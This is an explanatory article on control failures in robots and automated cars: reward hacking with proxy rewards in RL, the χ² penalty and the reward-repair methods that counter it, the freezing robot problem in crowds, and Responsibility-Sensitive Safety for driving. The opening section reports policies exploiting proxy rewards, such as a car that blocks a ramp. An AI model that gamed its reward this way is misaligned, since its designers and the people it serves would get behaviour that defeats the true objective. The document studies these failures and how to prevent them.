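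*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tested eight anomaly detectors on a simulated lunar lander, and the best had an average AUROC of 0.874. But its anomalies are faults such as noisy readings, delayed observations and a stuck actuator, all introduced a third of the way through a run. A policy that follows a wrong objective may have perfect sensors and behave the same way throughout a run. The benchmark is useful for testing whether detectors can find equipment faults, but its scores are weak evidence of whether they would flag the car on the ramp.

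### Why the correlation breaks

Average speed is a reasonable measure of traffic as long as people drive in the usual way. Laidlaw and colleagues built a definition of reward hacking on this observation. It starts from a reference policy, such as a model of ordinary human driving, and the situations and actions that occur when that policy is in control. A reward counts as a proxy if, across those situations and actions, it has a positive correlation, r, with the true reward. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy:

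J_true(π) < J_true(π_ref)

The definition excludes absurd proxies, such as the true reward with its sign reversed, because their failure is expected. It also sets the threshold at the reference policy's performance, since a designer whose optimised policy does worse would have been better off using the reference. This threshold is too low if the reference policy is poor. If the reference driver is careless, for example, a policy can avoid reward hacking under this definition and still be unfit for the road.

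In the traffic task, the reference policy imitates a standard driver model. In the insulin task, it imitates a conventional feedback controller that the simulator's original designers tuned. The proxy correlated positively with the true reward in both tasks, but the correlation broke down once a learner optimised the proxy.

This happens because r depends only on what the reference policy does. Human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on a ramp, so that situation barely affects the correlation, even if the two rewards assign it completely different values. Goodhart's law can take effect this way, because optimisation leads the policy towards situations with an unusually high proxy reward, including ones where nobody has checked whether the proxy still works.

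### Staying close to the reference policy

If the correlation is trustworthy only where the reference policy goes, a learner can be safer by staying nearby. Laidlaw and colleagues proved a lower bound on how much the true reward improves over that of the reference policy:

true improvement ≥ (1/r) × [proxy improvement − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Both improvements are in standard deviations of the respective reward under the reference policy. The term χ² (chi-squared) measures how differently the two policies distribute their time. If μ(x) is the share of time that the new policy spends in a given combination of situation and action x, with later moments discounted, and μ_ref(x) is the share under the reference policy, then

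χ² = Σ (μ(x) − μ_ref(x))² / μ_ref(x)

If r = 0.6 and the proxy improves by one standard deviation, then with χ² = 1 the true reward must improve by at least (1 − 0.8)/0.6, or a third of a standard deviation. With χ² = 4, the bound is (1 − 1.6)/0.6 = −1, so the true reward may have fallen. The bound holds only if the new policy never does anything that the reference policy never does.

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore trained policies to maximise the proxy reward minus a penalty proportional to √χ². Dividing by μ_ref(x) makes the penalty severe for entering situations that the reference policy rarely enters. If the new car stands on the ramp 50% of the time, χ² is about 24 when the reference car stands there 1% of the time and about 2,500 when the reference car stands there 0.01% of the time. Between the same two cases, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a more common penalty in training chatbots,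 rises only from about 1.6 to 3.9.

The researchers compared this penalty with one on differences in the actions alone. They ran each method five times and tested several penalty strengths. The table gives the median true reward, in thousands, at the best strength. Values closer to zero are better.

| Policy | Traffic | Insulin |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 |
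| χ² penalty on actions alone | −1.29 | −74.8 |
| χ² penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −43.4 |

Training on the proxy without a penalty produced a true reward about 25 times as bad as the reference policy's in traffic and eight times as bad in the insulin task. With a penalty on situations and actions, training on the proxy achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward. A penalty on actions alone worked well in traffic but did not beat the reference policy at dosing insulin, where small differences in dose accumulate. On the pandemic task, the χ² penalty on situations and actions prevented reward hacking but achieved only about a tenth of the possible improvement.

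These results make the method look better than it is, because the researchers used the true reward to choose the best penalty strength. Liu and colleagues object that a designer could not do this in practice. The choice of strength greatly affects the results. In traffic, a strength of 0.00001 gave a median true reward of −54,350, hardly better than no penalty. At double that strength, the median was −1,350, but the standard deviation across the five runs was 30,280, so at least one run must still have gone badly wrong. All five runs did well only after the strength was doubled again.

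### Later repairs

The penalty depends on an estimate of χ² from a second neural network, which learns to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. Liu and colleagues found that Laidlaw's original implementation trained this network too little, so the policy still entered situations the reference policy had never reached. Training the network more made this much less frequent.

Liu and colleagues also proposed a more pessimistic method. It considers every reward function that has the assumed correlation with the proxy, finds the one under which the current policy does worst, and trains the policy to do better under that one. The resulting policies had higher worst-case scores than Laidlaw's and competitive true rewards. The worst-case result is less impressive because the method maximises that score and the evaluation left out runs that entered situations unknown to the reference policy. Liu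 and colleagues acknowledge that considering too broad a set of rewards may make a policy overly cautious. They reduce this risk by limiting the set to weighted sums of known features, such as speed and headway, but the advantage shrank when the true reward included a feature they had left out.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues repair the reward function itself. They train a policy on the proxy, then show a judge pairs of runs, one from that policy and one from the reference policy. The judge picks the better run in each pair, and a neural network learns from these choices a correction to add to the proxy. When the proxy ranks a pair wrongly, training tends to lower the reward for the worse run rather than raise it for the better one. In traffic, this would reduce the reward for blocking the ramp and leave the rest of the proxy mostly unchanged. They then repeat the process with the corrected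 reward.

The method beat the reference policy on the traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks, and at the end of training it matched or beat every alternative the researchers tried, including a penalty like Laidlaw's. It also worked well when the reference policy was random. But the preferences came from a program that sampled them using the true reward, because paying experts for so many comparisons would have cost too much. A doctor comparing two long glucose records may be less consistent than the program. Further training on the repaired reward did not harm the policy in the traffic and pandemic tasks, but it eventually made the policy worse in the insulin task.

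## The robot that freezes in a crowd

The car on the ramp stopped because its reward favoured stopping. A robot with a reasonable objective can also stop if its path planner overestimates the risk of moving. Trautman and Krause (2010) described a common case in *Unfreezing the robot* and called it the freezing robot problem. Once a crowd is complex enough, the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe. The robot then stands still or makes needless manoeuvres, even though a usable path typically exists.

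### How separate predictions close a corridor

Planners of this kind first predict each pedestrian's path separately, then search for a path for the robot that avoids the predicted ones. A standard tool for prediction is the Kalman filter, which estimates a person's position and speed from noisy measurements and projects them forward. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, explains that the uncertainty grows with every step of the projection because no new measurement arrives to correct it.

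Suppose two people are walking towards a robot in a corridor 4 m wide. They are 8 m away, and the distance closes at 2 m/s, so they will reach the robot in four seconds. Each person is 0.5 m wide, and they walk 1 m and 3 m from the left wall. The robot is also 0.5 m wide and must keep 0.15 m clear on each side, so it needs a gap of 0.8 m.

To limit the risk of collision, the planner keeps the robot out of the region where each person will be with about 95% probability. This region extends two standard deviations to either side of the person's predicted position. If the variance of that position grows by 0.04 m² each second, the gap between the two people closes as follows.

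| Seconds ahead | Standard deviation | Space kept for the left person | Space kept for the right person | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 m | 0.75–1.25 m | 2.75–3.25 m | 1.5 m |
| 1 | 0.2 m | 0.35–1.65 m | 2.35–3.65 m | 0.7 m |
| 4 | 0.4 m | 0–2.05 m | 1.95–4 m | none |

The robot would pass the two people at four seconds, when the predicted regions cover the whole corridor. Every path forward exceeds the collision limit, so the robot stops or turns back. The planner recalculates as new measurements arrive, but it will not find a wide enough gap until the people are about three-quarters of a second away. In a steady stream of people, others will be approaching by then.

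### Why better individual predictions are not enough

One remedy is to make the predictions more precise. Some researchers built more detailed models of how individuals walk. Others kept the uncertainty at the level of the measurement noise, reasoning that the robot would replan anyway. This works in the corridor above, where a standard deviation of 0.05 m leaves a gap 1.3 m wide and the robot can pass.

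If a third person joins them and the three walk abreast at 0.8, 2.0 and 3.2 m from the left wall, the gaps between them are 0.7 m and the gaps beside the walls are 0.55 m. The robot needs 0.8 m, so it has no path even if the planner predicts everyone's path exactly. But if the person on the left moves 0.15 m towards the wall, the gap between them and the middle person widens to 0.85 m and the robot fits. People make such adjustments for one another all the time. The planner treats the gap as too narrow because it predicts where people would walk if the robot were not there.

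Trautman's thesis makes the argument general. The planner looks for the robot path f_R with the lowest expected cost,

J(f_R) = ∫ c(f_R, f₁, …, f_n) p(f₁, …, f_n | z) df

where f₁ to f_n are the paths of the n pedestrians, z is what the robot has observed, and c is the length of the robot's path plus penalties for collisions. With perfect prediction, p allows only one set of pedestrian paths, and J is the cost of steering the robot between them. Each extra person takes up more of a fixed area, so the lowest possible cost rises with n. Uncertainty makes matters worse by spreading each person over a larger area.

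Trautman and Krause's conclusion that uncertainty has little to do with freezing is too strong. Even according to the thesis, reducing uncertainty works below some crowd density. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) gives a more balanced account, in which growing uncertainty is one cause of freezing, but removing it does not prevent freezing unless the planner also models cooperation.

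### Predicting the robot and the people together

Trautman and Krause observed that people get through crowds by joint collision avoidance, each adjusting a little to make room for the others. Their planner therefore treats the robot as one more member of the crowd and predicts everyone's path together:

p(f_R, f₁, …, f_n | z) = (1/Z) × ψ × p(f_R | z) × p(f₁ | z) × … × p(f_n | z)

The separate predictions are still there, but the factor ψ links them, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. For every pair of paths and every moment, ψ includes the term

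1 − α exp(−d²/2h²)

where d is the distance between the two, h sets the safety margin and α sets how strongly the model rules out close encounters. With α = 0.99, the term is 0.01 when two paths meet at the same point, 0.40 when they are h apart and 0.99 when they are 3h apart.

The planner draws many combinations of paths from the separate predictions and weights each combination by ψ. It picks the most probable one, moves the robot one step along its path, and repeats with new observations. In the corridor, a combination where everyone walks straight ahead and the robot squeezes through gets a low weight, but one where the left-hand person moves over gets a higher weight, so the robot has a path again.

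The mistake is in the robot's estimate of risk, so lowering the collision penalty would be the wrong fix, as it was for the car whose sensors register obstacles that aren't there.

### The cafeteria experiments

Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, tested the idea in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. A wheeled robot had to cross 6 m between a buffet, a pizza counter and a soda fountain. The researchers collected 488 runs over about three months. The customers followed no script, but signs at the doors warned them about the robot and the filming. Overhead cameras tracked the customers, and the planner received the five tracks most likely to lead to a collision.

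The researchers compared a planner that predicted people's movements separately with two that predicted the movements of the robot and people jointly. One of the joint planners also estimated which food station each person was heading for, using data collected in the cafeteria beforehand. The separate planner had this information too. An operator stopped the robot if it came within 1 m of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision, and the researchers counted such runs as unsafe.

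| Planner | Runs | Unsafe runs | Unsafe runs, adjusted for crowd density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prediction, with destinations | 126 | 63% | 63% |
| Joint prediction, without destinations | 89 | 28% | about 42% |
| Joint prediction, with destinations | 108 | 19% | about 32% |

The last column adjusts for crowd density because the joint planners had a larger share of their runs in thin crowds. It applies each planner's failure rate at each density to the mix of densities that the separate planner faced. Joint prediction still fails less often, but its advantage falls from a factor of about three to about two with destinations, and from more than two to about one and a half without. Some of the densest groups contained only two or three runs of a planner, so even the adjusted figures are rough.

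With separate prediction, more than half the runs were unsafe at densities of 0.3 people per square metre and above. With the better joint planner, fewer than 30% were unsafe at densities up to 0.65. Above 0.8, where customers stood nearly shoulder to shoulder, all these planners consistently failed, and people found it extremely hard to steer the robot by remote control.

The separate planner's caution was dangerous. It had trouble finding a path through the crowd, so it tried to make the robot creep along the walls, where the robot could not move precisely enough to avoid collisions.

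A simpler reactive planner could only drive straight ahead or slow down, and it discarded any speed with too high a risk of collision. It was always safe, but it stopped moving forward when the density of the lunch crowd exceeded 0.55 people per square metre.

### When people do not make room

A planner that assumes people will yield may drive the robot at someone who has not seen it or does not want to move. Trautman accepts this objection for planners that fix the robot's path and predict that everyone else will adapt to it, and warns that such a robot would be "obnoxious" and potentially dangerous. Joint prediction gives neither side priority, so the robot may also yield.

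His other reply is that observations eventually outweigh the expectation of cooperation. Suppose the planner starts with a 90% probability that the person on the left will move over. Of the people who do, 95% have visibly started by the time the robot is 2 m away, while sensor noise makes 5% of the others appear to have started. If the person has not started by then, the probability that they will move over falls to

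(0.9 × 0.05)/(0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 32%

and the planner can look for another way round. Trautman reports seeing the robot go round unyielding people in the cafeteria.

This reply holds only if the robot has time to change course. The cafeteria robot's top speed with the reactive planner was 0.3 m/s and it could stop in half a second, so its stopping distance was less than 15 cm. A faster machine has to commit to a course when it has less evidence about what people will do.

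Cooperation also depends on people noticing the robot. The first version was a low base with a laptop and a camera, and customers hardly saw it in crowds denser than 0.3 people per square metre. Trautman and colleagues built it up to roughly the size of a human torso and added a sun hat and a tablet for a face. An operator stayed within a few metres during every run, which probably influenced how people behaved.

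*HiCrowd* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares five planners in simulations based on recordings of real pedestrians. In one condition the simulated people reacted to the robot, and in the other they followed their recorded paths without yielding to it. The figures below are percentages of trips, except for standstill, which is a percentage of time steps.

| Planner | Collisions, people react | Collisions, people do not react | Time-outs, people react | Time-outs, people do not react | Standstill, people react | Standstill, people do not react |
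|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiCrowd | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| MPC | 0 | 9 | 2 | 15 | 1.0 | 5.6 |
| CrowdAttn | 0 | 44 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| ORCA | 0 | 26 | 23 | 13 | 1.3 | 4.4 |
| SARL | 0 | 71 | 22 | 5 | 5.1 | 1.4 |

Model predictive control (MPC) plans a few steps ahead. The version here assumes that each person will keep walking at the same velocity, so its plans don't depend on anyone yielding. When people did not react, it had the fewest collisions but spent the most time stopped and timed out most often. *TASC* (2026) notes that ORCA, a geometric method, assumes that each party does half of the avoiding. It collided on about a quarter of trips when people did not do their half. The other two methods, CrowdAttn and SARL, are learned policies and collided even more often.

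These results support the objection, though they exaggerate the danger. A replayed pedestrian will walk straight into a stationary robot, which a real person would usually avoid. In the other condition, ORCA controls the simulated people, so they cooperate more reliably than a real crowd would.

HiCrowd relies less on people making room. A learned policy chooses a group already walking in a suitable direction, and MPC steers the robot along with it. The robot may take a detour, but it avoids pushing into people coming the other way.

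### Measuring how often robots still freeze

Researchers usually measure freezing as the share of time the robot stands still or nearly still. Zhu and colleagues count time steps at zero velocity, while *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal, 2026) counts those below a low speed threshold. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) reported cutting the rate of freezing by more than 80% in challenging scenarios. Its method predicts where the robot could freeze or get in people's way and steers it around that area.

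How often current systems freeze varies widely, even between tests of the same planner. SARL stood still for between 0.3% and 5.1% of the time across the four tests that Zhu and colleagues ran, but *SICNav* (2023) recorded a freezing rate of 26% for it. In the same comparison, the dynamic window approach, a widely used reactive method, had a rate of 55%, and SICNav's own planner, which combines prediction and planning in one optimisation, had a rate of 1%. Freezing rates are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the crowd and the test conditions.

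Time spent stationary is also a proxy for what designers care about, and it misses some kinds of freezing. When people reacted to the robot, ORCA was stationary for only 1.3% of the time, yet 23% of its trips timed out. Its average path was 40 m long, compared with 19 m for HiCrowd. Trautman and Krause had included needless manoeuvres in their definition of freezing, but on this measure a robot that wanders about scores better than one that sensibly waits for someone to pass.

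Collisions can also lower the freezing rate. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, a collision ends the trip. This may explain why SARL's standstill rate fell when people stopped reacting to the robot and 71% of its trips ended in collisions.

Zhang and colleagues report freezes as well as collisions and successful trips. They put 11 to 21 simulated pedestrians in an area of 9 m², a density of up to 2.33 people per square metre, far higher than in the cafeteria. With ORCA, the robot reached its goal without a collision in 95% of trials with 11 pedestrians but only 75% with 21, and it froze more often as density rose.

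Their own learned policy froze less than 1% of the time at every density and reached its goal without a collision in 86% of the densest trials. The training reward includes a penalty for closeness to people, which they scale down as more people surround the robot so that it does not outweigh progress. Without this scaling, the collision-free rate in the densest trials was 80%. Counting trials with collisions, the policy reached its goal in more than 98% of trials, so in at least 11% of the densest ones it arrived after a collision, which would be unacceptable around real people despite the low freezing rate.

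Field trials are more encouraging, though limited. *Deploying SICNav in the Field* (Samavi, Bhutani and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly 7 km of autonomous navigation in two hours, indoors and outdoors, an average of almost 1 m/s that leaves little time for long stops. Zhu and colleagues saw no freezing or collisions in 20 crossings of a busy science museum, where the robot often had to get past about ten people. For safety, it moved autonomously only while a supervisor held its handle, so visitors may have been making way for the supervisor.

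## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and the aim of never being to blame

A robot that allows for everything people might do may find no path it can take. Human drivers avoid this problem by assuming that others will behave reasonably. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), who worked at Intel's driving-technology company Mobileye, turned that assumption into a mathematical model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Its aim is that a car should never cause a crash for which it is to blame. They meant RSS as a constraint on any driving policy, though Abouelazm and colleagues adapted its following distance for a reward function.

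Responsibility-Sensitive Safety aims to ensure that a car is never to blame for a crash. It does not aim for zero crashes, because no car can guarantee that alone. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot stop its neighbours from swerving into it, and if it had to avoid such positions, it could not drive at all.

RSS's developers also wanted a safety standard that engineers could prove a car meets, because testing takes too long. They put the human rate at one death per million hours of driving and assumed that society would want machines to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating a rate of one death per billion hours takes about a billion hours of driving, or some 30 billion miles, and every change to the software restarts the count. Even a system ten times as dangerous as the target would have a better than one-in-three chance of driving 100 million hours without a death. Engineers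 can check whether a car keeps a safe distance at every moment of every drive, so RSS uses avoiding blame as a proxy for avoiding harm.

Companies that may have to pay for crashes also care about who is to blame. Vision Systems Design's *Mathematical formula for autonomous vehicle safety developed by Intel and Mobileye* (2017) presented the model as a way to bring certainty to questions of liability.

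### Five rules and a proper response

RSS is an interpretation of the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could hurt others. Courts work out what is reasonable case by case, but a computer needs a definition. The authors start from five common-sense rules:

1. Don't run into the car ahead.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Don't insist on the right of way when someone else has failed to give it.
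4. Take care where you can't see far.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another, you must.

Under the third rule, a car with a green light can still be to blame for a crash. If another car has run a red light and got stuck in the junction, the car with the green light must brake if it has enough room to stop.

The model then defines when a situation is dangerous and the "proper response", which is what each car must do about it. When one car follows another, the situation is dangerous if the gap is shorter than a safe distance. The rear car has a short response time, during which it may still accelerate up to a set limit. It must then brake at no less than a set rate until the gap is safe or it has stopped, and it may not set off while the gap is unsafe. The front car must brake no harder than a set maximum. Similar rules limit sideways movement for cars side by side.

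The proof that the rear car never hits the front car works by induction. The rear car begins parked and sets off only when the gap is safe. The cars cannot collide while the gap is safe, because it must become unsafe before it can shrink to zero. When it becomes unsafe, it is still just long enough for the proper response to prevent a collision, even if the front car brakes at the permitted maximum. The rear car therefore either regains a safe gap or stops and waits for one. In both cases the same argument applies again, and it repeats for the rest of the drive.

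Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the argument to lane changes, junctions, pedestrians and road users hidden from view. They conclude that if everyone followed the rules, no crashes would occur, a state they call "utopia". *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed the argument about following distance with KeYmaera X, a program for proving theorems about moving machines. Neither proof can establish that real drivers, sensors and brakes meet the model's assumptions.

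The car works out its proper response to each road user separately and obeys the strictest limit. This works only if the duties never conflict. Suppose RSS also required a car to speed up when someone approached fast from behind. If the vehicle in front of that car then braked, the car would have to accelerate and brake at the same time. The RSS paper uses this example to explain why a car has no such duty to the one behind it.

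### The following distance

The safe distance between two cars travelling in the same direction is

d = max(0, vρ + ½aρ² + (v + ρa)²/(2b) − w²/(2B))

Here v is the rear car's speed, w is the front car's speed, ρ is the rear car's response time, a is its maximum acceleration during that time, b is the minimum braking it then applies, and B is the front car's assumed maximum braking. The first two terms give the distance the rear car travels before it brakes, the third gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the front car's braking distance.

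If two cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the rear car may cover 10.4 m and reach 21.5 m/s before it brakes. If b = 4 m/s², it needs another 57.8 m to stop, while the front car stops in 25 m, so the safe distance is about 43 m. If b = 8 m/s², the rear car's braking distance falls to 28.9 m and the safe distance to about 14 m.

The table shows how these choices would affect traffic if every car were 4.5 m long and kept exactly the safe distance at 20 m/s.

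| Rear car's least braking, b | Front car's greatest braking, B | Safe distance | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | no limit | 68 m | 1,000 |
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 43 m | 1,500 |
| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 24 m | 2,500 |
| 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 14 m | 3,800 |

Every row uses the same physics, so the safe distances differ only because the assumptions differ. Raising the response time in the last row from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds would also lengthen the safe distance, from 14 m to 46 m.

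An early version of the paper had both cars brake at the same maximum rate. The later version separates b from B, which reveals a trade-off between braking gently and following closely. A car with b = 4 can brake moderately in response to danger, but it has to keep a longer gap. A car with b = 8 can follow closely, but whenever the gap becomes unsafe it must brake about as hard as it expects any car to, which is unpleasant for its passengers and dangerous for whoever is behind.

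### Who decides what is reasonable

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off in choosing B, the hardest braking the model allows for in the car ahead. A larger B makes the model's assumptions hold more often, since fewer cars can brake harder than that, but it also makes the driving more defensive. With no limit on B, the car would have to treat every moving vehicle ahead as if it were standing still. The researchers want regulators to set the values, which could differ between robots and human drivers and between dry and icy roads.

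RSS was designed from the start to be useful as well as safe, because its designers feared that an overly defensive car would confuse other drivers and block traffic. Their example of a careful but useless rule is to change lanes only when nobody else would have to adjust. Trautman and Krause's robot froze because its planner followed much the same rule in a crowd. RSS lets a car merge as long as the other drivers have room to respond.

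RSS also relaxes the worst case for hidden vehicles. A driver on a motorway often cannot see past the car ahead, which might suddenly swerve to reveal a stationary one. At 30 m/s (108 km/h) with braking of 10 m/s², the driver would need a gap of about 45 m to stop in time, and many drivers keep much less. RSS therefore allows a car to assume that the vehicle ahead is keeping a safe distance from whatever is in front of it.

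Setting the parameters of RSS is partly a social judgement. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) argues that the line RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a society accepts. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) describes the parameters as setting a "culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness" and expects companies to tune them to the place where a car operates.

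*Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), a study of German motorways, chooses b so that the formula roughly matches a German rule of thumb, by which the safe gap in metres is half the speed in km/h. With the study's values (ρ = 0.6 s, a = 5, b = 6 and B = 8 m/s²), the formula gives 48 m at 100 km/h, close to the rule's 50 m. With b = 4, it would have given 88 m. The formula's precision can therefore hide the fact that b was chosen to produce a familiar distance.

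There is little evidence on whether RSS is too cautious for real traffic. The German study used drone recordings and selected pairs of cars that broke the RSS distance at some point. It therefore shows that some drivers follow more closely than even these values allow, but not how common this is. *Parameterisation of lane-change scenarios from real-world data* (2022) describes a lane change, modelled on road data, in which the gap stayed near the RSS minimum most of the time and dipped slightly below it towards the end. When the speeds were changed by 2 m/s, the gap was too short. These examples suggest that RSS with moderate values requires gaps close to the shortest that people leave in ordinary driving, but they come from a handful of scenarios, and RSS controlled none of the cars.

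*SafeCast* (2025), a system for predicting how traffic will move, estimates acceleration and braking limits from the recent paths of surrounding vehicles instead of fixing them in advance. Its developers say that this makes the model less conservative. But limits learned from local drivers will also reproduce local tailgating, and the gap that most drivers keep may be too short for them to stop safely.

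Standards bodies have considered what safety models should assume. Mobileye's public web page *responsibility sensitive safety* names a Chinese industry standard that uses RSS to define the safe distance, the dangerous situation and the proper response. The page also lists IEEE 2846, then still in preparation, as a standard for safety considerations in automated decision-making, with a working group open to the whole industry. The IEEE, an engineering association, published it in 2022 as a standard on the assumptions in models of safety-related driving behaviour. Agreeing that a model must assume some limit on the front car's braking does not settle whether that limit should be 8 or 10 m/s².

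### Crashes that a blameless car can still have

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that a car approaching a crossing on a green light may drive at normal speed, on the assumption that a pedestrian waiting at the red light will stay put. If the pedestrian steps out when the car is too close to stop, the car is not responsible.

Suppose the pedestrian steps out 15 m ahead of a car that responds in half a second and brakes at 8 m/s². At 50 km/h the car needs 19 m to stop, so it hits the pedestrian at about 29 km/h. At 40 km/h it needs only 13 m and stops in time. Whether the car should have slowed down beforehand depends on how likely the pedestrian was to step out, how badly the impact would hurt them and how much the delay matters. None of these affects whether the car is to blame. A human driver who saw the pedestrian staring at a phone would probably slow down even if they would not be to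 blame for a collision.

Under the fifth rule of RSS, when another road user has failed to respond properly and a crash is coming, the car must take evasive action if it can, by braking or moving aside. It plans the manoeuvre on the assumption that the other party will carry on as before, and the manoeuvre must not break the car's duties towards anyone else. A car that neglects this counts as responsible. Blame in RSS is broader than the legal fault described earlier, because it covers some crashes that another party started.

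Mobileye gives the example of a car that veers into the next lane, against the lane markings, because an object suddenly appears in its path. Di, Dawid and Muehlheusser, in *When Engineering Meets Economics*, point out that the car stays safe by breaking the law, so somebody will have to explain and justify what it did.

By design, the duty begins only once the situation is dangerous, so it would not have made the car slow down for the waiting pedestrian. The limit is there because a duty to prevent every crash might force cars to drive extremely slowly all the time. That is a reasonable concern, but a car can drive well below 50 km/h without crawling, and a yes-or-no test of blame gives it no reason to do so.

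In some crashes, nobody is to blame. For example, a car may swerve at the last moment to avoid a stationary car, and the car behind, whose view was blocked, may hit it. The following car was entitled to assume that the car ahead was keeping a safe distance. The car ahead broke the rules but was not in the crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that responsibility is unclear here. Their guarantee of no crashes still holds if everyone complies, but in mixed traffic a car can follow every rule and still hit a stationary vehicle.

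The definition of blame also leaves out delay to other people. A parked car breaks none of the following-distance rules, and neither does one that stays 43 m behind the next car in a rush-hour queue while other drivers pull into the gap. RSS relies on the driving policy's reward to encourage progress. But RSS is a constraint that the reward cannot override, so if its parameters are too strict, the car has to wait no matter how many people it delays.

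Blame is still useful as one test among several. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, imagine automated cars that cut pedestrian deaths by 90%, with every remaining death caused by a car rolling through a stop sign. They doubt that the public would accept this. Those cars would fail a test of blame even though they would pass one based on total harm.

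### Brakes, ice and worst cases

The most detailed criticism of the formula came from a project to validate it, reported in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019). The project had funding from Intel, Weast's employer. The paper confirms the formula for common situations but finds that it can miss collisions that happen partway through braking, because it compares only the two cars' stopping positions.

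Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s and the rear car has much better brakes, with b = 8 m/s² and B = 4 m/s². With ρ and a as before, the formula gives a safe distance of zero. But the front car starts braking first, so the rear car gains 0.9 m on it during the response time and another 1.5 m before their speeds match. The rear car therefore needs a gap of about 2.4 m to avoid a collision. The original proof rules out this case by assuming that b is smaller than B. Koopman and colleagues add a second calculation for cases where the rear car is faster and brakes better.

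Variation in grip is a bigger obstacle. Braking depends on the tyres, the slope, bends in the road, the temperature of the brakes and the surface under each wheel. In snow, the front car may brake on a cleared track while the rear car, slightly to one side, is on ice. Koopman and colleagues calculated the safe distance for two cars at 25 m/s (90 km/h) under many combinations of braking ability. The figures here assume that the front car can brake at up to 1 g (9.8 m/s²).

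| Rear car's least braking | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| 0.05 g | 695 m |
| 0.1 g | 338 m |
| 0.3 g | 100 m |
| 0.4 g | 70 m |
| 0.5 g | 52 m |
| 0.6 g | 41 m |
| 1 g | 17 m |

If a company chose the first row so that its guarantee held on every road, its cars would leave a gap of almost 700 m in front of them even on dry roads. Koopman and colleagues expect that other road users would not tolerate this. If the company chose the sixth row, the guarantee would fail on ice.

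Their remedy is to divide driving conditions into many small sets, such as dry and level or icy and steep, and to prove safety within each using its own limits. The car estimates which set it is in and keeps the corresponding distance. It can base this estimate on what usually happens as well as on sensor readings. A row of parked cars at midnight calls for little extra caution, but a ball rolling into the street calls for a lot, because a child may follow. They note that traffic would never move if cars assumed every parked vehicle was hiding a child.

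This is a sensible way to limit excessive caution, but it gives up much of the appeal of a proof. A car that wrongly judges the road to be dry may keep 41 m where it needs 695 m, and the proof does not establish how often that will happen. Koopman and colleagues acknowledge that the uncertainty remains and leave the mathematics of switching between sets to future work.

### Being struck from behind

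Under RSS, a car may brake at any rate up to B, and the driver behind must leave room for it. Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s brakes at 7 m/s² because its sensors mistake a shadow for an obstacle. A human driver following one second behind at the same speed takes 1.5 seconds to respond, then also brakes at 7 m/s². The driver hits the car at a closing speed of about 38 km/h and takes the blame for following too closely, although the false alarm triggered the crash. If the car had braked at 3 m/s², the same response would have kept the driver at least about 14 m away.

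*Vision Zero* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2018) proposes a way to reduce the risk that automatic emergency braking gets a car hit from behind. This braking acts in the last second or two before an expected impact, and in some cars it reaches 1.5 g. Because of the risk, manufacturers tune it to produce very few false alarms, so it misses more real dangers. The proposed system begins braking earlier, as soon as the gap becomes unsafe, and builds up the force gradually. The driver behind then has time to react, so a false alarm does less harm and engineers can make the system more sensitive.

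They designed this version for cars with human drivers, but the reasoning applies equally to driverless ones. One drawback is that a car that brakes gently at first needs a longer safe distance. They estimate that the system would prevent about 99% of front-to-rear crashes, assuming it would fail in fewer than one dangerous situation in a hundred. By comparison, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found from crash records that existing warning and emergency-braking systems reduced front-to-rear crashes with injuries by 64%.

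Crash records could show whether automated cars are struck from behind unusually often, but the count means little without the distance driven and a fair comparison group. Koopman and Widen list what a fair comparison with human drivers must account for, including road type, weather, the age and equipment of the vehicles, and whether to include drunk drivers. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile varies by a factor of about five with road type alone. A driverless taxi that spends its day in city queues is exposed to many more chances of being hit from behind than a car on an open motorway, so comparing it with a national average per mile would be unfair.

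The choice of comparison can reverse a result. Koopman and Widen cite Goodall's analysis of early users of a driving-automation feature, which estimated that their crash rate was 11% higher with the feature on than with it off. The same cars still looked much safer than the average American car, which lacked their other safety equipment. Those figures cover all crashes, but a study of rear-end crashes would face the same choice of comparison.

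Even if a well-matched comparison showed an excess of rear-end crashes, it would not establish their cause. A car reported as "struck from behind while slowing" may have braked for a child or for a shadow, and in either case the following driver may have been looking at a phone. To distinguish these cases, investigators need the car's braking record, its sensor data, evidence of what was in the road, and evidence of how closely and attentively the other driver was following. A stronger test would run two versions of the braking software on the same streets in otherwise identical cars. If the cars that braked more gently were struck less often, the difference could reasonably be attributed to the braking, even though the following driver would be to blame under RSS in both groups.

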